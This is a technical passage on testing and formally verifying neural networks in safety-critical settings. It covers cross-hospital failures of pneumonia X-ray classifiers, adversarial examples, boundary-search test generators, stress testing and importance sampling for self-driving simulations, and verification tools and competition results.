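A network that reads X-rays has much less software around it than one that helps to drive a car, so it is easier to tell whether the network itself caused a failure. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems to test whether networks trained at some hospitals would work at others. The networks were less accurate on X-rays from other hospitals. The screening task was simulated, so no patient was harmed, but a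 hospital that relied on the original test results when buying such a network could have been misled.

Suppose developers pool equal numbers of X-rays from two hospitals to train a network to detect pneumonia. At hospital A, 30% of the patients have pneumonia, perhaps because it X-rays mainly very ill people, and at hospital B 1% do. The two hospitals' machines produce slightly different images. A network could do well on the pooled images by learning to tell the machines apart and giving every image from A a high score and every image from B a low one, without using any information about the lungs.

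When the network scores a randomly chosen pair of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, it gives the patient with pneumonia a higher score 57% of the time, an equal score 42% of the time and a lower score 1% of the time. With ties broken at random, it ranks the pair correctly 78% of the time. A held-out test set from the same two hospitals would confirm this figure. At a third hospital, where every image comes from the same machine, the network would do no better than chance.

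The 2023 paper *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* shows how large such a drop can be. It tested four standard networks on children's X-rays from a public dataset collected in Guangzhou, then repeated the experiments on images from a hospital in Hainan. It measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of cases a network finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, and is 1 for a perfect network. The best network averaged 0.84 on the Guangzhou images. On the Hainan images, one network's average score fell by 0.19, the largest drop of the four, and its score for viral pneumonia fell by 0.32.

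The researchers called the good results on public data spurious, but there are other possible explanations for the drop in performance on the Hainan data. The Hainan hospital based its diagnoses on tests for the pathogen as well as on X-rays and symptoms, so the labelling standard changed along with the images. If repeating the experiments meant retraining the networks on the Hainan images, the drop shows only that those images were harder to classify. A clean external validation would test the trained network, without retraining, on images from another hospital that used the same standard of diagnosis.

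### How far the cases generalise

Each of these cases proves that a gap existed, but not how common such gaps are. The Austin incidents are on record because the district's school buses carry cameras, and a district without them might have had just as many and never known. A failure rate can't be calculated from the 12 citations without also knowing how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus and waited properly. Even when the distance driven is known, one accident is too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. At the usual 95% confidence level, one accident is compatible with an expected number anywhere from 0.025 to 5.6, a more than 200-fold range.

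It is also hard to tell from the records how often neural networks are to blame. NHTSA's recall form has a field for the cause, which Waymo left blank, though it explained the fault elsewhere on the form. The field contains only "NR" in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, on the dragging accident, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, on an earlier Cruise fault in predicting the movement of articulated vehicles.

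Of the four main problems, better component testing would clearly have caught only the one with the chest X-ray networks, because developers can run a network on another hospital's images before anyone there relies on it. At Uber and Cruise, component tests could have helped only if someone had first added the missing case to the requirements (for Uber, a person crossing away from a crosswalk; for Cruise, a person lying under the car). Before the accidents, each was one of thousands of situations an engineer might have listed. Waymo's predictor could have passed all its own tests, and only a test of the complete driving software at a school bus stop would have exposed the fault.

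## Can searching for boundaries and rare failures do better than sampling?

A test fleet could easily drive for years without seeing an accident like Cruise's in San Francisco, because nearly all random tests cover situations the network already handles. A tester can instead search for failures by checking how close the network came to failing on one test and using that to choose the next. This finds failures much faster than sampling. But many of the inputs it finds are pictures that nobody could label with confidence, and even a long list of genuine failures doesn't show how often the network will fail in use.

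### Where is the boundary?

In ordinary software, testers look for failures at the boundaries stated in the requirement, such as 1,000 ft for the altitude alert. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that adds two integers. A tester picks five values for each integer (the smallest, the largest, their neighbours and one from the middle) and tries every combination, which takes 25 tests.

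A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the same method would need 5¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ tests. Those tests would also be in the wrong place, because setting pixels to pure black or pure white doesn't show where the network's classification changes from "pedestrian" to "lamp post". Training determines where that boundary lies in the 150,528-dimensional input space, and no requirement specifies its location.

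A tester can tell when an input is getting close to a decision boundary. Most classifiers output a confidence for every class, and the boundary between two classes is where their confidences are equal and higher than all the others. So the tester can change an image and watch the two confidences converge.

### Adversarial examples

The nearest boundary to an ordinary photograph can be surprisingly close. Suppose a simple detector takes 10,000 pixel values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), multiplies each by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and reports a pedestrian if the sum is above zero. For one image, the sum is 1. If somebody darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every other pixel by 0.02, each change lowers the sum by only 0.0002, but all 10,000 together lower it by 2, to −1. The detector no longer reports a pedestrian, although no pixel has changed by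 more than 2% of its range.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If every pixel moves up or down by 0.02 at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02. A tester using random noise would almost never reach the boundary, but one who knows the weights can reach it in one step.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, extended this step to networks that are not linear:

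*x*′ = *x* + *ε* × sign(∇ₓ*J*(*x*, *y*))

Here *J* is the error that training tries to reduce, for image *x* with correct label *y*. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* measures how the error changes with each pixel. The method uses only the gradient's sign, moving every pixel by *ε* in the direction that increases the error, while the weights that training would adjust stay fixed. In the best-known example, *ε* was 0.007. The network was 57.7% confident that the original image showed a panda and 99.3% confident that the altered one showed a gibbon, though people can't see any difference.

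The straight line from the original image to the altered one must cross a boundary, so an adversarial example proves that a boundary lies very near an ordinary input, but not that a car's input will ever cross it by accident. In the linear example, the effect of random noise would have to be about 50 times its typical size to flip the answer. Adversarial examples are a more direct threat when somebody might alter the input on purpose, for instance by putting stickers on a road sign.

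### DeepJanus: pairs on either side of the boundary

For safety, testers would rather find boundary inputs that could occur without an attacker. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, a tool for finding such inputs. It describes a handwritten digit by the curves of its pen strokes and moves the points that control those curves, instead of changing pixels directly. The result is a different digit that still looks handwritten. The tool describes roads in a driving simulator in the same way.

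DeepJanus looks for pairs of similar inputs, one that the network handles correctly and one that it doesn't:

1. It copies an input that the network handles correctly and slightly alters one of the two copies.
2. It runs the network on both and scores them. For a digit, the score is the confidence in the right answer minus the highest confidence in any wrong one. For a road, it is half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the lane centre. Either way, a negative score means failure.
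3. It multiplies the two scores. Scores of 0.6 and 0.2 give 0.12, and scores of 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.03, which is closer to the boundary. A negative product means that the pair straddles it.
4. It favours pairs that are close together and unlike the pairs it has already found, alters them again and repeats. The digit experiments ran for 4,000 rounds.

The resulting collection is a rough map of the boundary, which Riccio and Tonella call the frontier. They summarise its size as a radius, the average distance from a plain reference input *Ω* to the inputs *m* in the frontier set *S*:

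radius = (1/|*S*|) × Σ dist(*m*, *Ω*)

The reference is a neat computer-font digit or a straight road. A larger radius means the network tolerates more distortion before it fails.

To see whether the map is informative, the researchers compared good and poor versions of two networks. The good digit classifier was 99.1% accurate and the poor one 84.3%. The good lane-keeping network had learned from a set that included 30 varied roads, and the poor one from a single wavy road. People judged the digits, while the researchers judged the roads against American highway guidelines, which recommend a minimum curve radius of 47 ft at 15 mph.

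| | Good version | Poor version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| misclassified digits that a person still read correctly | 69 of 90 | 82 of 90 |
| the person's average confidence in those (−2 to +2) | 0.46 | 1.52 |
| roads that made the car leave its lane but met the guidelines | 1 of 142 | 56 of 229 |
| frontier radius, digits | 10.60 | 10.33 |
| frontier radius, roads | 57.2 | 55.6 |

The road result is the most useful. With one exception, the good network left its lane only on roads that broke the design limit, and that exception met the limit by less than half a foot. The digit result is less reassuring, because people could still read most of the digits that the good classifier got wrong, though they weren't very sure.

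The radius is not very sensitive to classifier quality. The poor classifier makes about 18 times as many errors as the good one, but its radius is only 2.5% smaller. For roads, the difference in the table could be due to chance (p = 0.09), although the radius measured on the correct side of the boundary did differ significantly. People distinguished the versions much better. Two judges compared 100 pairs of digits, with one digit in each pair from each classifier's frontier. Both found the poor classifier's digit easier to read in 77 pairs and the good classifier's in 4.

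The baseline, DLFuzz, adds noise to pixels. It produced a radius of 9.89 for the good classifier and 9.98 for the poor one. The difference was not significant, so its boundary inputs did not show which classifier was better.

### Mimicry: blending two classes

DeepJanus needs a description of the input that a program can change, such as a set of curves, and nobody has one for a photograph of a street. Weißl's tool, Mimicry, instead uses StyleGAN, an image generator that turns random numbers into a stack of layers and turns those into a picture. The first few layers mostly control content such as shape and viewpoint, the next ones texture, and the last ones colour.

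Mimicry generates a picture of the chosen class, say a 5, and checks that the classifier gets it right. If the classifier's second choice is 6, Mimicry generates a 6 and blends the two stacks:

new layer = *κ* × (layer of the 5) + (1 − *κ*) × (layer of the 6)

Every layer has its own *κ*, so the result can have most of the shape of one digit and the stroke thickness of the other. A search algorithm then adjusts the values of *κ* to minimise the imbalance

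|confidence in 5 − confidence in 6| ÷ (confidence in 5 + confidence in 6)

This value is 0.33 for confidences of 0.60 and 0.30, 0.02 for 0.46 and 0.44, and zero on the boundary. A second objective rewards blends that differ from earlier ones.

Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with two other tools, DeepJanus and Sinvad, on five image datasets, using one classifier design, WideResNet. Each tool could query the classifier up to 15,000 times for each boundary image. DeepJanus works on only three of the datasets, and Sinvad adds random noise inside a simpler image generator than Mimicry's. Mimicry generally got closer to the boundary than either of them, although its lead over Sinvad on handwritten digits could be chance. On photographs, Mimicry took nearly seven minutes to run 15,000 steps, while Sinvad took eight seconds.

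About 20 people per dataset then looked at a sample of the images and ticked every class they could recognise:

| | Any class recognised: Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus | Either of the two blended classes recognised: Mimicry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| handwritten digits | 97% | 79% | 83% | 88% |
| clothing | 94% | 76% | 82% | 70% |
| house numbers | 87% | 67% | 79% | 57% |
| small photographs | 80% | 59% | – | 56% |
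| larger photographs (ImageNet) | 71% | 71% | – | 25% |

The last column should be read with care, because a boundary image isn't necessarily a failure. On handwritten digits, people recognised the original digit 46% of the time and the other digit 42% of the time. If people can't tell whether an image is a 5 or a 6, it's reasonable for the classifier's boundary to be there. The worrying images are those that everybody reads as a 5 but that lie near the classifier's boundary, and somebody has to look at the images to find them. On the larger photographs, where Mimicry blended mostly fish and birds, people often saw a third class or nothing they recognised.

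Inputs that fall between classes occur on the road. Uber's software, for example, kept reclassifying a woman with a bicycle. A tester could use a tool like Mimicry to look for such cases, but would still have to decide how the car should respond to them.

### BayesWarp: choosing the next change by its uncertainty

A search can also waste tests by finding one weakness and then exploiting it repeatedly. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) describes a tool, BayesWarp, that tries to avoid this. It computes which pixels most influence the network's decision and draws boxes around them, covering at most 60% of the image. Inside the boxes it lays a grid of no more than 4 × 4 cells and changes the pixel values cell by cell. The search therefore has only a few numbers to choose, instead of 150,528 pixel values.

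For each wrong class in turn, BayesWarp tries to increase

*f* = *λ* × (confidence in the wrong class) − (1 − *λ*) × (confidence in the original class)

where *λ* is the wrong class's share of the two confidences. With confidences of 0.1 and 0.9, *λ* is 0.1 and *f* is −0.80, so nearly all the weight is on undermining the original answer. As the wrong class gains ground, the weight shifts towards promoting it.

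A statistical model, fitted to the changes tried so far, predicts *f* for an untried change and gives a standard deviation for the prediction. BayesWarp picks the candidate with the highest sum of the two. For example, it picks a change with a prediction of −0.20 ± 0.25 over one with −0.10 ± 0.05, because the first sum is 0.05 and the second is −0.05. The first change has the lower prediction, but that prediction is so uncertain that the true value might be much higher.

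Duan and colleagues started from 100 correctly classified images per dataset and allowed 10,000 changes to each. They tested six networks against three older tools, which use the activity of a network's units to guide the search. These are the results for three of the networks:

| Failures found | Best older tool | BayesWarp | BayesWarp with random choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-5 (handwritten digits) | about 1,650 | 3,829 | 191 |
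| ResNet18 (small photographs) | about 4,090 | 5,265 | 263 |
| ResNet50 (larger photographs) | about 4,390 | 5,604 | 280 |

The BayesWarp columns are for one of its three variants. The last column shows that random changes found only a twentieth as many failures as guided ones, with the same boxes and budget.

The comparison with older tools is less clear, partly because each of them ran on only two of the three datasets. More importantly, a "failure" here is any change in the network's answer, and no person checked whether the altered image still showed the same thing. Duan and colleagues used another network to measure similarity and rated 71% of BayesWarp's failures as highly similar to the original, compared with 58% for the best older tool. They also retrained the three networks in the table on 1,000 of the failures, which raised accuracy on ordinary test images by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage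 points. Retraining on inputs from a standard adversarial attack lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 2.3 points. These results are indirect evidence that most of BayesWarp's images kept a sensible label.

### Is it still a 5?

The strongest objection to all these tools is that they may change the correct answer as well as the network's output. If a tool distorts a 5 until it looks like a 6 and the classifier labels it 6, the tool reports a failure even though the classifier is right. Ordinary programs can reject bad input, such as a negative number given to a square root function, but a classifier of animal pictures will name an animal even for a photograph of a car.

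In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022), the creators of DeepJanus tested their own tool and four others. They call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task. Each tool produced 100 misclassified versions of the digit 5 in handwriting and another 100 on house numbers, and two people looked at every image. Their published percentages imply roughly these numbers of images that both people accepted as valid and that still showed a 5:

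| Tool | What it changes | Handwriting (of 100) | House numbers (of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepXplore | lighting and patches of pixels | 69 | 41 |
| DLFuzz | pixel noise | 98 | 35 |
| Sinvad | random noise inside an image generator | 56 | 6 |
| Feature Perturbations | early layers of an image generator | 50 | 28 |
| DeepJanus | curves | 89 | 4 |

About four of the 100 "failures" that DeepJanus found on house numbers were real. Sinvad's images looked like realistic house numbers, but most no longer showed the original number.

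On handwriting images, pixel noise is the change most likely to preserve the correct label, because it hardly alters what a person sees. For the same reason, it is a poor test of how a network handles new situations, and real cameras rarely produce such noise unless they malfunction. Riccio and Tonella therefore consider tools that add pixel noise more relevant to security testing than to functional testing. Changing an image's shape or content is a better test of whether the network can generalise, but it is more likely to change the correct label.

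Better image generators have solved only part of the problem. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three types of generator using 364 human assessors. One was a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise. On house numbers, large steps with this model produced a misclassified image from all 95 usable starting images. The assessors agreed that 22 of those were valid, and only four still showed the original digit. Smaller steps produced fewer misclassifications (66) but more real failures (15). Results were much better for photographs of pizza, with 65 real failures out of 71, perhaps because a pizza can change a lot and still be recognisable.

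Automatic filters can help check whether generated images are valid, but not whether their labels are correct. Riccio and Tonella tested two filters that flag images a network trained on the original data cannot reconstruct well. The results matched human judgments 78% of the time. But the filters rejected virtually all of DeepJanus's house-number images, although people recognised 61% of them, and accepted every photograph from Sinvad, although people recognised only 60% of those.

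Another option is to keep the generator close to typical images. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), this raised the share of handwritten digits that people accepted from 44% (11 of 25 images) to 80%, but only two people judged them. Presumably this approach also finds fewer rare failures, since testers don't expect those among typical images. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) lets people answer "unsure" and counts those images separately, which is sensible for inputs near a boundary.

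Defenders of tools like BayesWarp argue that a small change to an input shouldn't change a network's answer, whatever the label. This is a good argument when the change is too small to affect the right answer, but it fails near a real border between 5 and 6, where the right answer has to change somewhere. Yet the number of errors found is still the most common score in coverage-guided test generation, according to Guo and colleagues, and a tool can raise that score by producing meaningless inputs.

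### The most likely way to crash

Testing on single images also can't show whether a mistake matters, because a steering network may be wrong for one frame and recover in the next. A tester has to run the whole drive, normally in a simulator, to find out whether the car leaves the road.

Adaptive stress testing searches such simulations for the most likely path to a failure. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to look for near collisions with ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. The tester chooses the disturbances *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ at each step of a run, such as sensor errors or a pedestrian's movements, and has a model *p* of how likely each one is. The search looks for the run that maximises

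log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂) + … + log *p*(*x*ₜ)

among all runs that end in a failure. (Each probability may depend on what has happened so far.) A common way to do this is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward. Likely disturbances cost it little, unlikely ones cost more, and a run that ends without a failure gets a large penalty, which is smaller for a near miss.

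For example, suppose a car estimates a pedestrian's position by averaging four camera frames. The error in each frame follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm, independently of the others, and the car fails if the average is off by 20 cm or more in one direction. Many combinations of errors would do it:

| Errors in the four frames (cm) | Log-probability relative to no error |
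| --- | --- |
| 80, 0, 0, 0 | −32 |
| 40, 40, 0, 0 | −16 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | −8 |

A search for any failure might return the 80 cm error, which an engineer would reasonably dismiss as a freak event. Adaptive stress testing should return the last row, which is *e*⁸ ≈ 3,000 times as likely as the second row. That failure shows that the car is vulnerable to moderate errors that all point the same way.

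But the most likely path is only one of many, so its probability isn't the failure rate. In this example, we can calculate the rate from the standard deviation. The average of four errors has a standard deviation of 5 cm, so an average of at least 20 cm is four standard deviations out and happens in about one run in 32,000. Realistic simulations have no such formula for the failure rate.

### Making rare events common

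Importance sampling estimates the rate by making dangerous events more frequent in the test and then correcting for it. If *p* is the probability of a run in real traffic and *q* its probability in the test, then

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ), summed over the runs that failed

Suppose a lorry cuts in sharply on one drive in 10,000, and the car then crashes one time in 100. The true rate is one crash per million drives, so 10,000 ordinary simulated drives would probably show none. If the tester makes the lorry cut in on half of all drives, 10,000 drives contain about 5,000 such manoeuvres and 50 crashes. The tester then weights each crash by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, because the test made crashes 5,000 times as common as they really are. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 14%. Ordinary simulation would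 need 50 million drives to be as precise.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the tester overlooks a cause of crashes. Suppose the car also crashes half the time when low sun blinds the camera, which happens on one drive in 100,000. This adds five crashes per million drives, so the true rate is six times the estimate. In a test of 10,000 drives, there is a 95% chance that no such crash appears and the tester reports one in a million with a small margin of error. If one does appear on a drive without the lorry, it has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 200 in a million. More drives would eventually correct the estimate, but a tester who has seen no such crash has no reason to think they are needed.

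Long drives cause another problem because each run's weight is the product of one factor for every decision by every simulated road user. If 100 decisions each raise the weight by 10%, it grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 14,000, and a few runs can dominate the estimate.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, concentrated testing on critical moments. They trained the surrounding simulated cars to make dangerous manoeuvres and left uneventful driving out of the training. They reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing without biasing the estimate. At that rate, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. However, the speed-up depends on the car and the traffic, and the estimate is unbiased only for the traffic model used in the test.

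### From the simulator to the road

Running a simulator faster doesn't correct errors in how it models the world. In the pedestrian example, the errors in the four frames were independent. Real errors often aren't, since a pedestrian who is half hidden in one frame is usually half hidden in the next. If the same error persisted through all four frames, averaging wouldn't reduce it, and the car would fail in 2.3% of runs instead of 0.003%. An estimate that assumed independence would be about 700 times too low, however many runs the tester made.

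A simulator also can't produce failures that depend on conditions it leaves out. DeepJanus tested lane-keeping networks on flat roads with fresh markings and no fog, and the networks had been trained on images from the same simulator. Volvo's simulation of the Uber crash assumed perfect sensors, so it couldn't show whether the car's own radar and camera would have detected the woman in time.

Testers can repeat the failures they find in simulation on a closed track and discard any that don't recur. This check can't reveal failures that the simulator is unable to produce. Feng's team partly addressed this problem by driving a real car on test tracks among simulated traffic, so the tests included real brakes and tyres. But simulated cars don't appear in the real car's camera images, so such a test doesn't cover the camera network unless somebody adds the traffic to those images.

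### What a search can and cannot show

A found failure is solid evidence, provided that a person confirms the correct answer. One valid road on which the car leaves its lane proves that something is wrong, and the developer can start fixing it the same day. The methods differ in what else they provide:

| Method | Result | Still unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gradient-sign step, BayesWarp | inputs that change the network's answer | whether the new answer is wrong, and how often such inputs occur |
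| DeepJanus, Mimicry | a sample of inputs along the boundary | the parts of the boundary that the search didn't reach |
| adaptive stress testing | the likeliest failure it could find in the simulator | the total probability of failure |
| importance sampling | a failure rate with a margin of error | failures that the test or the simulator left out |

Only importance sampling can replace the counts from a test fleet, and only to the extent that the simulator is accurate. The 5,265 failures BayesWarp found on ResNet18 can't be converted into a failure rate, because its search targeted failures.

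A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence than it seems. If 10,000 inputs drawn at random from real operation produce no failures, the tester can claim the 3/*n* limit on the failure rate. A search of 10,000 steps supports no such limit, because the algorithm chose the inputs and nobody knows what share of real inputs resembles them.

A search may also find no failures because it was a poor search. On the four networks for photographs, BayesWarp found a failure for every starting image. When random choices replaced the guided ones, it found failures for only about 5% of the images. A tester who had only the weaker version would have wrongly concluded that the network was stable around the other 95%. Ruling out a failure near a given image requires a proof that covers every possible change within that distance.

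## What can formal verification prove about a network?

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network for every input in a stated set. It takes a network *f*, a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of acceptable outputs, and tries to decide whether

for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) is in *Y*

The possible answers are "true", "false" and "unknown". A "false" normally comes with a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output lies outside *Y*.

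The most common property is local robustness. An engineer picks one image *x*\* and lets every pixel value change by up to *ε*:

*X* = all images *x* with |*x*ᵢ − *x*\*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel value *i*

*Y* = all outputs in which the class the network gave to *x*\* still has the highest score

A 32 × 32-pixel colour image contains 3,072 values. With *ε* = 1/255, each value can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down. This allows up to 3³⁰⁷² ≈ 10¹⁴⁶⁶ different images, and a proof covers all of them.

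A safety rule about physical variables has the same form. For the motorway predictor that Cheng and colleagues checked, *X* was the set of inputs with a vehicle on the left, and *Y* was the set of outputs with a low enough leftward speed.

### A proof with two inputs

A tiny network is enough to show how verifiers work. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

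*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*y* = *h*₂ − *h*₁

The property is that *y* is never negative. Random tests could only put a limit on how often it fails.

The simplest way to cover every input is interval bound propagation, which calculates a lowest and highest value for each quantity, layer by layer. Here *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 1. In the same way, *h*₂ lies between 0 and 2. The lowest possible *y* is therefore 0 − 1 = −1. This bound doesn't prove that *y* is never negative, but it doesn't show that any input makes *y* negative either. In fact, no input gives −1, because *h*₁ = 1 requires *x*₁ = 1 and *h*₂ = 0 requires *x*₁ = 0. Interval bound propagation ignores this connection between the two units, and in a deep network the resulting error accumulates from layer to layer.

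Linear bound propagation keeps some of the connection by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ is never negative, so *h*₂ is simply *x*₁ + *x*₂. The other unit can be on or off. Its input *z* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ runs from −1 to 1, and over that range ReLU(*z*) never rises above the line (*z* + 1)/2. So

*y* ≥ (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 = ½*x*₁ + 1½*x*₂ − ½

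which is at least −0.5. The bound is tighter but still doesn't prove the property.

The remaining error comes entirely from *h*₁, so the verifier splits the problem on whether that unit is on:

- If *h*₁ is on, *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂.
- If *h*₁ is off, *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂.

Neither expression can be negative, and there is no third case, so the property holds for every input.

| Method | Treatment of *h*₁ | Proved lower bound on *y* |
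| --- | --- | --- |
| interval bounds | anything from 0 to 1 | −1 |
| linear bounds | at most (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 | −0.5 |
| splitting on *h*₁ | exact in each case | 0 |

Splitting the inputs into smaller squares would not have worked. In the corner square where both inputs run from 0 to 0.01, interval bounds give *y* ≥ −0.01. Smaller squares bring the bound closer to zero, but it always stays below zero.

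### How the tools handle thousands of units

When only one unit is undecided, a person can check both cases. Tools for larger networks differ mainly in how they avoid checking every case.

One approach hands the problem to an optimiser for mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided unit gets a switch *d* that is either 0 (off) or 1 (on). For *h*₁ the constraints are

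*h*₁ ≥ 0, *h*₁ ≥ *z*, *h*₁ ≤ *d*, *h*₁ ≤ *z* + 1 − *d*

The constraints force *h*₁ = *z* if *d* = 1 and *h*₁ = 0 if *d* = 0. The optimiser then minimises *y* and gets 0. If *d* could be one half, the minimum would be *y* = −0.5 at *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 0, the same as the linear bound. The problem is hard only because *d* must be a whole number.

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, searches for a counterexample and postpones the splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. Suppose it looks for an input with *y* ≤ −0.1. It first ignores the link between each unit's input and output, and may find *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 0, *h*₂ = 0 and *h*₁ = 0.1. That satisfies the linear constraints, but *h*₁ should be 0. Setting it to 0 makes *y* too high. Raising *x*₁ to 0.1 makes *h*₁ correct but means *h*₂ should be 0.1 too, which again makes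 *y* too high. The algorithm splits on the unit only after several failed repairs, and then it finds no solution in either half.

Branch and bound combines splitting with the cheap linear bounds:

1. Bound the output over the whole set. If the bound proves the property, stop.
2. Otherwise pick an undecided unit and create two subproblems, one with the unit on and one with it off.
3. Bound each subproblem, discard those that pass, and split the rest again.
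4. Stop when no subproblems remain, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

Splitting 30 undecided units could produce 2³⁰ ≈ 1 billion subproblems, but the verifier usually proves the property on most branches long before it has split every unit in them.

The leading tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* as a combination of linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. The α stands for adjustable slopes. Any line *αz* with a slope between 0 and 1 stays at or below ReLU(*z*), and the best slope depends on the property being verified. For example, proving that ReLU(*z*) − *z* is never negative for *z* between −1 and 1 requires a lower bound of at least 0. A slope of 1 gives exactly 0, but a slope of 0 gives only −1.

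The *β* lets the tool use the information gained by splitting. In the half where *h*₁ is on, *x*₁ − *x*₂ can't be negative. For any *β* of zero or more, the tool can therefore subtract *β* × (*x*₁ − *x*₂) from the quantity it is minimising and still get a valid lower bound. This step isn't necessary in the worked example, but it is in many harder problems.

### Why no method is always fast

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Interval bounds are sound, but they are incomplete because they failed to prove a true property in the example. Branch and bound on ReLU networks can be both sound and complete, given unlimited time.

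Completeness alone is of little use for safety. A program that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete, because true properties have no counterexamples, so it returns "true" for all of them. But it is not sound, because it also returns "true" when a counterexample exists and the search misses it.

For ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed solution to such a problem quickly, but no known method finds solutions quickly in every case. The standard proof shows that networks can encode 3-SAT, a known NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause.

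To turn a formula into a network, let each variable be an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The clause above becomes the unit ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*). For inputs of 0 and 1, the unit outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output of the network is

*y*₁ = 1 − (sum of all the clause units)

so *y*₁ ≥ 1 only if every clause is true. A second output rules out fractions such as 0.5. It adds up ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1) over all the variables, which is zero if each is exactly 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. An input with *y*₁ ≥ 1 and *y*₂ ≤ 0 therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on every 3-SAT formula.

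That result is about the worst case. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built this way from formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them within the time limit.

### Results from the 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks. These benchmarks contained 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers ran the tools on cloud computers of equal cost, awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one.

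The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances, or 94%. Its results on six of the benchmarks show how uneven that figure is:

| Task | Weights in each network | Time per instance | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| classify sentences | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 6 min on average | 45 | 17 | 0 |
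| classify small photographs (transformer) | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| recognise traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| classify small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| classify large photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The sentence benchmark accounts for almost a third of all instances, and its networks are tiny. Without it, the tool's share falls to 91%.

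A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the transformers, yet the tool proved every property of it. Some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change, which presumably leaves few units undecided. Transformers also contain operations that are not piecewise linear, so fixing each unit as on or off no longer makes the problem linear. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly +1 or −1.

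The solved shares don't estimate how often ordinary images are provably safe. For the transformers and CIFAR-100, the benchmark's designers removed images that a basic bounding method could handle. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but have more undecided units. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 instances, some original and some rewritten, and the third-placed tool, PyRAT, solved 78%. A property can therefore be hard to prove because of how the network is built, even if the function it computes is simple.

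Splitting made a large difference to the number of properties proved. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, ran a quick search for counterexamples and then tried linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 violations compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982.

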